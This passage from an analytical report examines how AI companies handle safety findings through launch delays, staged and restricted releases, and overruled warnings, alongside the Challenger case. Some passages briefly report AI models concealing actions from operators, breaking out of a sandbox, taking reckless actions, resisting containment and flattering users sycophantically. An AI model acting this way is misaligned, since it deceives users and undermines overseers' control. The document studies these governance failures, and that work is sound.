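The July delay may have had other causes. Aidan Clark, who led the project, said OpenAI wanted to release "a model we're proud of along every axis", which could include quality as well as safety. Hours before OpenAI announced the delay, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K2, a large open-weight model that reportedly beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on complex tasks. OpenAI might have wanted more time to compete with it, although it would have had only a few hours to decide that.

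This delay fails the test's second condition in any case, because Altman postponed the launch to get a result, not in response to a bad one.

OpenAI released the model in August 2025 under the name gpt-oss. The company's researchers had first trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, since someone with the weights could do the same. These extra tests supported the release. OpenAI reported that even this version stayed below its High threshold and did worse overall than o3, a model the company already sold.

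The tests may still have been worth the delay, because it makes sense to demand more evidence before an irreversible release. They would have been pointless only if OpenAI had intended to release the model regardless of the results.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from that December. OpenAI missed that date and shelved the feature in March 2026. Some of the company's advisers and employees had reportedly warned against it.

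The plan to launch erotica in ChatGPT changed, but warnings are weaker evidence than test results. An adviser who predicts that lonely users will become too attached to an erotic chatbot may well be right, but an executive can respond with a different prediction. A measured failure is harder to dismiss. For example, if testers had found that the age check treated 1% of minors as adults, and a million minors used ChatGPT, the company would be offering erotica to 10,000 of them, and someone would have to decide whether that was tolerable.

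OpenAI also had business reasons to abandon adult mode. It sells to schools and employers, so a scandal about children and sexual content could have done it serious harm. The feature would also have taken up engineers' time, required costly age checks and invited lawsuits, and OpenAI could drop it without damaging its main products. Abandoning it would have been reasonable even if every adviser had supported it.

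The warnings and the business reasons are also connected, because the harms advisers warn about are part of what makes a scandal expensive. Their warnings may have persuaded executives who were thinking mainly about money. But warnings made before the original launch date evidently weren't enough to get adult mode cancelled then, and the public evidence doesn't show that later ones were decisive. It is best counted as a cancellation with safety among its causes.

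### What the cases share

Across these cases, OpenAI lost time and some revenue, but it always had its main product to sell. It was selling GPT-5.6 Sol while it prepared GPT-6 Astra, and it was selling GPT-6 Astra when it cancelled GPT-6.1. The long-running model had no paying customers, the open-weight model was free to download, and adult mode was an optional feature. These cases therefore provide little evidence about what OpenAI would do if a severe finding threatened a launch it badly needed.

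OpenAI's leaders also kept control of the decision each time, and in the two strongest cases the findings were hard to explain away. An executive doesn't need statistics to understand that a model concealed its actions from its operators or broke out of a sandbox to publish its work. It is harder to justify cancelling a launch because a failure rate rose from 1% to 2%.

Outside pressure may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to pause some work in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom thought the company was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. He argued that more of its researchers would have left without the pause, and he expected market pressure to affect how long such efforts would last. Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its safeguards made a similar pause unnecessary.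 In November it announced a pause on general releases, which is difficult to judge in the same way because the company gave a broad reason rather than a particular finding.

The public record is also biased in two directions. It misses some findings that delayed a release, because a developer can postpone an unannounced launch by two weeks without outsiders knowing. It also misses launches that went ahead despite a severe finding, unless somebody leaks the finding or users encounter the failure themselves.

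Selective disclosure can make the process look much better than it is. Suppose testers report one critical finding before each of ten launches, and four of those findings delay the launch. If the company announces two of the delays and never mentions the other eight findings, it will appear to outsiders that 100% of critical findings delayed a launch, when the true figure is 40%.

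## Staged and restricted releases, from voice features to cyber tools

Instead of postponing or cancelling a launch, a developer can let a few people use the product or let everybody use part of it. In a staged release, the developer gives a model or feature to successively larger groups and checks the results before each expansion. Restricted access limits who may use a capability or what they may do with it, and the limits may be permanent.

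Companies also add users gradually for reasons unrelated to safety. They may be short of servers or want the publicity of a waiting list. In a staged release, the next group gets access only if the results from the previous group are good enough, whereas a rollout limited by capacity expands when the servers are ready. If nobody at the company can name a result that would keep the second group out, the release is an ordinary gradual rollout, even if a safety team is monitoring it.

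### What each stage has to show

Suppose the company behind the invented voice assistant plans three stages before full release:

| Stage | Users | What the team measures | What stops the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 staff and paid testers | Imitations of a real person's voice; conversations cut off by mistake | Any imitation, or fewer than 10,000 conversations |
| 2 | 20,000 volunteers in six languages | The same, split by language and background noise | Any imitation, or fewer than 300,000 conversations |
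| 3 | A tenth of customers | The same, plus reports of fraud and how quickly staff act on them | Any confirmed fraud, or a report left for more than a day |

The minimum numbers of conversations are there because a stage can otherwise pass by being too small to fail.

Suppose the assistant imitates a real person once in every 100,000 conversations. The chance that 10,000 independent conversations contain at least one imitation is 1 − 0.99999^10,000, or 9.5%, so the first stage will probably show no imitations. The chance rises to 95% for 300,000 conversations and 99.995% for a million. If the company skipped the later stages and customers had five million conversations a day, the assistant would imitate a real person in about 50 of them.

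If users and monitors together catch only one imitation in 20, a trial of a million conversations has a 39% chance of revealing the problem, and the company would need about six million conversations for a 95% chance.

In a trial, a failure is discovered only after it has happened to somebody. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the trial has to be large enough to produce three on average, however rare the failure is. That may be tolerable for a voice imitation that the company can apologise for, but not for a model that might help someone release a pathogen. For harms like that, developers have to rely on testing beforehand and on restricting access.

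Choosing the right users for a trial can matter more than adding users. Suppose the imitations happen only when people talk to the assistant while driving, and in one of every 1,000 of those conversations. If 1% of all conversations take place while driving, the overall rate is still one in 100,000. A trial among office workers would never reveal the problem, but 10,000 conversations in cars almost certainly would.

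Small stages are also poor at revealing deliberate misuse, because invited users have little reason to attack the product. They are equally poor at revealing harms that take months to develop. A four-week trial can't show how a year of conversations with a model affects a lonely person. During early testing of GPT-4o, OpenAI saw users tell the model things like "This is our last day together." The company thought these remarks seemed harmless but wanted to study the effects over longer periods.

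### GPT-4o's voice mode

OpenAI demonstrated a new voice mode for ChatGPT, based on GPT-4o, in May 2024. It released the model's text and image features immediately, after testing that critics later said was too fast, but held back audio. In the announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI said it still had to work on infrastructure, usability and safety.

OpenAI planned to give the voice mode to a small group of paying users in late June, but said it needed another month to reach its "bar to launch", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI delays release of new ChatGPT Voice Mode*. The company said it had to make the model better at detecting and refusing certain content, improve the user experience, and prepare its infrastructure to serve millions of people in real time.

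Preparing infrastructure for millions of users was a good reason to delay the wider release until autumn, but it doesn't explain well why a small group couldn't get access in June. Work on content refusals and the user experience is a likelier cause of the June delay, though OpenAI did not say how much of the month-long delay was due to each. Safety concerns probably contributed, but the public record doesn't show that the launch would have gone ahead in June without them.

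By then, OpenAI had nearly finished its outside red teaming. The testers, more than 100 people from 29 countries, together spoke 45 languages. Ten of them began with early versions that could handle only a single exchange, and nobody held real-time conversations with the model until the final phase.

OpenAI turned many of the findings into repeatable tests. The main results for audio were:

| Finding | Safeguard | Result in OpenAI's tests |
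|---|---|---|
| The model sometimes imitated the user's voice | Preset voices only, and a classifier that ended the conversation if the voice changed | The classifier caught every meaningful deviation; 96% of its alarms in English were correct, and 95% in other languages |
| It could identify people from their voices | Training to refuse | Correct refusals rose from 83% to 98% |
| It guessed at sensitive traits, such as a speaker's background | Training to refuse or hedge | Correct responses rose from 60% to 84% |
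| It might say aloud what it would refuse to write | Existing safety training, and a filter on transcripts | Audio answers scored 1.0 for safety, against 0.99 for text |

OpenAI published the voice classifier's perfect score without the number of clips tested, so the score is less informative than it looks. The 96% figure may not hold in ordinary use. Because real deviations are rare, even a low rate of false alarms could mean that most of the conversations the classifier ends are innocent.

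The result for disallowed content is less reliable because OpenAI tested the model with written prompts converted into clean synthetic speech. Testers had seen signs that poor recordings, background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's safeguards, and OpenAI's remedies were still at an early stage. Noise also seemed to contribute to the voice imitations. OpenAI linked some of them to short, often inaudible messages, such as those sent when a user coughed or was driving with the phone hands-free. In one recording, the model shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice like the tester's.

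A small public trial suits this kind of problem because people use the feature with different microphones and in different places, such as kitchens and cars. OpenAI began one on 30 July, when it offered the voice mode to a small number of paying subscribers (Axios, 2024). The model could speak only in four preset voices, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI opens limited access to ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode on mobile*, and OpenAI instructed it not to sing, to avoid reproducing copyrighted songs. OpenAI published the system card describing the model's failures nine days after the first users got the feature.

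On 24 September, OpenAI began extending the voice mode to all Plus and Team subscribers, except those in the European Union, the UK and four other European countries, who had to wait, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers*. OpenAI promoted five new voices and better accents in its announcement. It does not appear to have published how often the model imitated anyone during the eight-week trial, or what rate would have stopped the trial from expanding.

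OpenAI had said in June that it would expand access "based on what we learn" and that the timing depended on safety and reliability, which fits the definition of a staged release. But it had also announced a target of autumn for all Plus users before any of them had tried the feature, and outsiders can't tell whether the trial's results or the target date determined when access expanded.

### Voice Engine and the voices that came later

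OpenAI has been slower to let people copy voices on purpose. Its Voice Engine, developed in late 2022, can imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes how the company released it in stages. From September 2023, OpenAI used Voice Engine in an earlier ChatGPT voice mode, and from November it offered developers six preset voices. Both releases used synthetic voices based on actors OpenAI had hired, so customers couldn't choose whom to copy.

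The company then planned to offer voice copying to as many as 100 developers. It cut the number to about ten after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers, according to The Japan Times (2024). OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) announced the smaller preview on 29 March. Partners needed the speaker's explicit consent and had to tell listeners that the voice was artificial. They could not let their own users create voices. OpenAI marked the audio to make it traceable and monitored how partners used the model.

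It also said that any broad release of such technology should verify that the original speaker is knowingly adding his or her voice, and should block voices too similar to those of prominent people. Outsiders can check these two conditions, which makes this preview a better example of a staged release than the GPT-4o trial.

OpenAI still restricts voice copying. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to the Custom Voices product but limited it to eligible customers for safety reasons. As of October 2026, customers had to seek approval before copying a voice from a recording. The speaker also had to record a fixed sentence of consent, and the system rejected the request if the voices in the two recordings didn't match. This largely meets the first condition, although a fraudster might fake the sentence with another company's voice-copying tool.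 The developer guide doesn't mention a list of blocked voices, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has met the second condition.

Any developer who uses OpenAI's models can now create a voice from a written description. OpenAI forbids requests for a named person's voice and warns that the results may not be unique. Someone might still get close to a well-known presenter's voice without naming her, by adjusting the accent, pitch and raspiness. This is harder than uploading a clip, but it bypasses the consent recording.

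The earlier trials also influenced the GPT-Live models of July 2026. In ChatGPT, the models speak only in preset voices and have safeguards against imitating real people, IT Brief UK reported. To test them, OpenAI used recordings that users of the older voice mode had agreed to share, and chose cases where the older models had not responded well. Each stage of a release should produce this kind of evidence from real users to make the next test harder.

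Red-teamers also attacked GPT-Live early in development, before safety training. They found that it already followed OpenAI's rules on voice copying and impersonation, so the company concentrated on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI also promised to reassess the cyber safeguards before giving the models more tools.

OpenAI still required a separate request for custom voices when it opened GPT-Live-1 to developers in September, according to *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). Developers can therefore use the rest of the model without access to its riskiest function.

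### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic applied a much tighter restriction in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model announced that the company would not make it generally available, largely because of these abilities.

Anthropic stated that its decision to withhold its most capable model did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it had concluded that catastrophic risks from the model remained low. Withholding the model when the company's main safety policy did not require it speaks well of the people who made the decision, but it also means that the policy contained no condition for ending the restriction.

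Anthropic had also, for the first time, set aside 24 hours to review the model's behaviour internally before giving staff wide access. An early version passed, and staff got access on 24 February. Anthropic later reported that early internal versions had occasionally taken reckless actions, and that it had discovered problems in its safety processes after using the model internally. A 24-hour review was likely to miss rare behaviour, just as a trial of 10,000 conversations would probably miss a one-in-100,000 failure.

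Anthropic gave access to outside organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. Partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and it came with $100 million in usage credits, Willison noted. In early June, Anthropic expanded it from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

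Glasswing gave defenders time to repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. It was less useful for testing whether the model was safe to release to the public, because contracted professional defenders don't behave like criminals, so the evidence for a wider release had to come from elsewhere. Anthropic tested new cyber safeguards on a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7. According to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*, this testing could shape a public release of Mythos.

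That release came on 9 June, nine weeks after the April announcement, as a new model called Claude Fable 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model passes questions on certain topics, including cybersecurity and biology, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Approved defenders got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned to widen that access through programmes for security organisations and some life scientists, according to VKTR.

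Anthropic said the safeguards activate in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. This figure measures how much the safeguards inconvenience users. Judging whether the release was safe would require knowing how many dangerous requests get past them.

Restricted access also gets weaker as the number of approved organisations grows. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker take over its account. The chance of at least one takeover in a year is then about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Anthropic can reduce the damage by monitoring how partners use the model, but vetting an organisation is a poor way to predict whether one of its employees will fall for a fake login page.

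### Astra and Daybreak Blue

OpenAI also varied access by the model's capabilities when it released GPT-6 Astra to paying users in September 2026. For advanced cybersecurity work, it planned to give access first to a small group of alpha testers, then extend it through Daybreak Blue, one level of its programme for approved defenders.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) had introduced two levels of access three weeks earlier. Daybreak Blue covers defensive tasks such as finding flaws, analysing malware and checking that fixes work. Daybreak Red also allows offensive tasks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* sets out a similar scheme for GPT-5.5, under which OpenAI reserved work such as exploit development for a specialised model with stronger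 identity checks.

The levels exist because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. A hospital's security engineer may need a working exploit to find out whether a software flaw is dangerous. Refusing all such requests would deny the engineer that test, but a model that helps everyone also helps attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been running into frequent refusals from leading models. OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol three days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra.

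Tiered access depends on knowing who is using the model. Under OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, approved partners can build Daybreak Blue or Red into their own security products and services. This should get the tools to hospitals and small firms that would never apply for access themselves, but it makes users harder to identify because OpenAI relies partly on each partner to know its customers.

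OpenAI did not say what results it required from the alpha test before Daybreak Blue members got Astra's advanced abilities. A useful condition would cover both the benefits and the dangers. For example, the company could require that testers' reports had led to repairs in a stated number of programs, that no tester had lost control of an account, and that red-teamers posing as approved users had failed to get help attacking somebody else's network.

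### Whether staging turns a no into a slow yes

A sceptic could argue that staging rarely prevents a release and mostly makes it easier to approve. An executive who would hesitate to release a model to ten million people may agree to 1,000, then to 100,000, without ever considering whether it should reach ten million. By the last stage, customers depend on the product and the sales team has made promises. A clean result from a small trial also seems to justify a wider release, even when the trial was too small to reveal the failure.

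The cases offer some support for this. OpenAI set a target date for the full voice release before the trial began. It told users to expect "more friction than we ultimately intend" from Astra's safeguards at launch, so it already planned to reduce that friction. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic released a Mythos-level model to the public less than three months after finding no existing safeguards sufficient for one.

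But approving a release after a delay is right if the company first refused because a safeguard was missing and has since built one that works. The decision should be judged by whether the dangerous part of the release changed in the meantime. With Fable 5 it did, at least by design, because Anthropic routes the riskiest questions to a weaker model. The objection to delayed approval would be much stronger if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview itself to everyone after two months without incident among its partners.

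Some restrictions have lasted. More than two and a half years after the Voice Engine preview, OpenAI still doesn't let the general public copy a voice from a recording, despite obvious demand. OpenAI also withdrew its long-running model from staff until it had added safeguards.

That withdrawal is the only one of these cases in which results from a limited release are publicly known to have led to its reversal. OpenAI did cut the Voice Engine preview from 100 developers to about ten, but it acted on outside advice before the larger group had tried it. The objection therefore holds against staged releases that have no stated condition for stopping, and in most of these cases the companies have published none.

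OpenAI's exemption for launches already covered by a Safeguards Report leaves a related gap. If the first report covered the full release, a feature might go from 1,000 users to ten million without the Safety Advisory Group looking at what the first 1,000 experienced.

A company could avoid this by setting an end date for each stage. Access would then switch off unless a named executive had read the results, signed off on the next stage and explained in writing why the trial should continue.

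## Findings overruled or cut short under schedule pressure

A delay or a staged release gives testers at least part of what they asked for. When a launch goes ahead on time despite a warning, critics usually say the company overruled its testers. That can mean four things, each with its own remedy. The examples in the table use the invented voice assistant that imitates a radio presenter.

| What happened to the finding | In the voice-assistant case | What would have helped |
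|---|---|---|
| The decider heard it and disagreed | The executive listens to the recording and launches anyway | A decider with less at stake, or a duty to give written reasons |
| The company shortened the testing | Testers get three days instead of three weeks, and find the imitation after launch | More time, or an older version to launch instead |
| Other measures outweighed it | Trial users love the assistant, so a tester's unease counts for little | A rule, set beforehand, on which results can offset a tester's warning |
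| It never arrived | A manager deletes the tester's recommendation from the memo | A second route to the decider |

Microsoft disagreed with OpenAI's warning about the Bing chatbot, while OpenAI's directors learned of the GPT-4 test in India too late to prevent it. A single launch can have more than one of these problems, as the space shuttle Challenger's did.

### Challenger and the reversed burden of proof

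The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber-like seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas from escaping through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later took testimony from the people who had argued about that advice by telephone.

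The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier flight, with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had got past the first ring in two joints. Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly argued that cold would make the rings harder and slower to seal, but he couldn't quantify his concern when others on the call asked him to. Someone also pointed out that gas had got past a ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C), so temperature wasn't the only cause.

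Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing ones.

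Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president, Jerry Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend launching.

Lund said afterwards that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The data were inconclusive, which would have stopped the launch if Thiokol had still needed to show that the joint was safe. The launch went ahead because its engineers instead had to show that the joint would fail, and they could not.

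The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that Boisjoly could never have proved that the seals would fail, because most of them held. A tester who finds that a model imitates someone's voice in 1.5% of attempts has a similar problem, because the model probably won't do it in the next demonstration.

Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider. He also testified that the launch criteria set no limit on joint temperature, so he had needed no waiver. When Thiokol came back on the line with its new recommendation, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly thought he had already made his case and that managers were entitled to decide.

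The managers at Marshall and Thiokol heard the warning and rejected it, but it never reached the officials above them. Mulloy spoke that night to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, about bad weather in the area where ships would recover the boosters. He did not mention the argument about the O-rings, which he considered settled at his level. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that if he had known, "we wouldn't have launched". Thomas and Aldrich also did not know that Mulloy had waived a launch constraint on the joints for six flights in a row.

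### How a warning sign becomes normal

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer". In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) recounts that she chose Challenger as an example of organisational misconduct and studied three of the most controversial alleged rule violations in depth. She found that the managers had followed NASA's rules. She started again, reconstructed the decisions about the boosters back to 1977, and concluded that the accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct".

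Vaughan's explanation is the normalisation of deviance, which Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes as a process in which departures from safety norms become ingrained through production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture. When a shuttle came back with a damaged O-ring, engineers analysed the damage, judged it tolerable and cleared the next flight. They then compared any new damage with what they had last accepted, so the limit of acceptable damage moved without anyone deciding to move it. Vaughan stresses that engineers and managers came to this view together, in a passage from her 1996 book quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*.

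Vaughan's account can be reconciled with that of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which also found that NASA and Thiokol had failed to recognise the fault, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. Vaughan explains why a scorched O-ring no longer alarmed people by 1986, and the commission explains why Thiokol's managers gave way the night before the launch. But the remedy depends on whether managers knowingly broke the rules. If they did, NASA could have replaced them, but if they followed the rules, their replacements would probably have made the same decision.

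AI developers risk the same drift when they judge a model mainly against its predecessor, as OpenAI did with much of its evidence on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. If a company allows each model a failure rate up to 10% higher than the last one's, the rate could reach 2.6 times the original after ten releases, even though every model passed. A fixed limit prevents this, provided the company doesn't raise it after each launch.

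### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, and some of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests for catastrophic risks to meet it. Three people familiar with the matter described this to the Washington Post, whose report appeared in the Sun Journal. The tests took one week, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work and would allow more time in future. A member of the Preparedness team said anonymously that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed", and that the team was rethinking its whole approach.

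In April, he and the company's leaders agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests for weeks and had human evaluators ready in several cities.

The earlier version was a good precaution because it made a bad result much easier to act on. The launch and the party could still go ahead with the older model. But somebody had to recognise an alarming result in time, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

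Testing was shortened in this case, but the team is not publicly known to have missed a severe finding as a result. Employees had expected the model to pass. The party invitations prove little, since any company plans its launches in advance. But a clean result after one week of testing is weaker evidence than one after four.

Suppose four weeks of testing would catch a serious flaw 80% of the time, and the chance of catching it is the same each week. One week would then catch it only about 33% of the time (1 − 0.2^(1/4) ≈ 0.33). Testers usually find the obvious flaws first, so one week probably does better than 33% overall, but it does worse on subtle flaws.

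### The sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the update had passed review.

The model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group and compares the results. Some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company considered holding the update back because of the testers' unease, but launched it because users had responded well.

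By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It said the launch was "the wrong call".

The testers' concern reached the people making the decision, but other measures outweighed it. OpenAI's account mentions no deadline, so schedule pressure may not have affected the decision.

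Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the hands-on testers. That mistake was much harder to see beforehand. The newsletter Interconnects says that odd-seeming models are common in AI development and that it can be very hard to identify what is wrong with one. It estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release. A vague complaint from a few testers will usually be overruled when that many scores are good.

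A stronger criticism is that the A/B test could not have settled the question. One of its measures was users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to the model's training. OpenAI believes this addition helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The test therefore partly measured whether the model had learned to please people. A sycophantic model would score well on that measure, so the good result was no reason to dismiss the testers' concern.

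OpenAI promised to treat problems in areas such as deception, hallucination and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned malicious users, and OpenAI had used its measures of deception more to track progress than to block launches.

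The promise may help explain why deception counted against GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, even though deception is not a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI does not appear to have said so publicly.

### Bard and the missing recommendation

Google opened its chatbot Bard to some users on 21 March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. One employee who tested it beforehand called it "a pathological liar", and another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report.

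That month, two reviewers in Google's Responsible Innovation group recommended blocking the release in a risk evaluation. According to people who spoke to the New York Times, Jen Gennai, who led the group, removed the recommendation and played down the risks. The Times report appears in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

Gennai replied that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that she then escalated the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who chose a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google also said it had limited the release because of these debates.

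If Gennai is right, the leaders heard about the risks and decided they were tolerable. But in neither account did the reviewers' recommendation reach the leaders. They may have read a full list of risks without learning that two people whose job was to assess those risks wanted to stop the launch.

Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive Bard's flaws if it was called an experiment. According to Gennai, that label also took away the reviewers' say over the release. But the label did not make Bard safer for the people who would use it, since bad advice on scuba diving could still kill someone.

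The reviewers were under pressure. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had told executives on a review council that releasing AI was the company's priority. Gennai recalled Walker's message as "Let's get in line" in a recording that the New York Times reviewed.

Google also scored its products on their readiness for release. In December 2022, Gennai suggested to her group that 80% or 85% might be enough for fairness, while child safety would stay at 100%. The figures are debatable, but her staff heard about the lower standard three months before the launch and could object to it, whereas readers of the final risk evaluation never saw the recommendation that had been removed.

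### Meta's AI companions

Meta released AI companions, chatbots designed to keep users company, in early 2024. In a lawsuit over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram, New Mexico's attorney general obtained messages in which staff objected to the companions. The messages became public in a court filing in January 2026. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (DZRH News, 2026), a Reuters report, describes them. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it advisable or defensible to let adults create romantic characters under 18. Antigone Davis, Meta's global safety head, agreed that staff should push to block this.

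Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg seems to have sided with the safety staff on that question. According to a message from February 2024, he believed that adults should not be able to have romances with such characters, and that companions should not have explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers. But he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", according to a summary of a meeting that month. In March, an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that Meta's generative AI leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

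Meta accused the attorney general of cherry-picking documents. In posts quoted by Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026), Meta spokesman Andy Stone also argued that the documents contradicted Reuters' headline, which said Zuckerberg had blocked curbs on the chatbots. Stone has a point about explicit conversations, but the message he cited does not rebut the claim about parental controls.

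The documents in the filing include nothing Zuckerberg wrote, so the claim about parental controls depends on an employee's account of what other managers said he had decided. If those managers were right, he heard the objection and disagreed, but they may have used his name without asking him, in which case the objection never reached him.

Sinha and Davis were objecting to a design, not reporting a test result. The trial that began in February 2026 also brought out some test results. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) concerned a product that Meta had not released, so those tests are not evidence that Meta released a product despite its testers' findings.

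Damon McCoy, a computer scientist testifying as an expert witness, told a New Mexico court that internal documents showed Meta had released chatbot features without proper testing (Hughes, 2026, *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*). If so, testers had no chance to produce findings that could be overruled.

Meta lost the case in March 2026, when a jury imposed $375 million in penalties. In August the judge added $567 million and ordered restrictions on AI chatbots, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). Meta said it would appeal. The rulings dealt with harm to children across Facebook and Instagram, so they do not establish who rejected which safeguard for the companions in 2024. Meta had suspended teenagers' access to the companions in January 2026 until it could build a new version.

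### A dispute before any launch

In November 2026, more than two dozen sources described a growing gap between the power of unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic and people's ability to control them, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reported that some staff also accused management of putting the race to win ahead of safety.

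Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, offer narrower products to a limited group or stop training more powerful models, according to the report summarised in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026). Restricting models to internal use would not fully address their concern, because the sources said some models were hard or even impossible to contain during internal testing.

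The models were still unreleased, so it is too early to say that anyone overruled these employees about a launch. Six days after the report, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. The company's leaders evidently shared some of the employees' worries, though the timing doesn't show that those worries caused the pause.

### What a tester's flag is worth

Whether a company should delay when testers raise a flag depends on how often they are right and on what a mistake would cost. Suppose one launch in 20 has a serious flaw. Testers flag 80% of the flawed launches and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones. In 1,000 launches, the results would be:

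| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flagged launches, 40 are flawed, so a flag means a 30% chance of a serious flaw. Let *H* be the harm that the delay averts if the launch is flawed, and *C* the cost of the delay. Delaying pays if:

(40/135) × *H* > *C*

So *H* must be more than about 3.4 times *C*. If a two-week delay costs $10 million, the company should wait when the flaw would do more than about $34 million of harm.

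This calculation assumes that:

- the company knows how often launches are flawed and how often testers are right;
- a delay costs the same whether or not there is a flaw;
- the repair always works, since a delay that fixes only half of the flaws would pay only if the harm exceeded 6.8 times the cost;
- the company can express harm and cost in the same units, and cares only about the average outcome.

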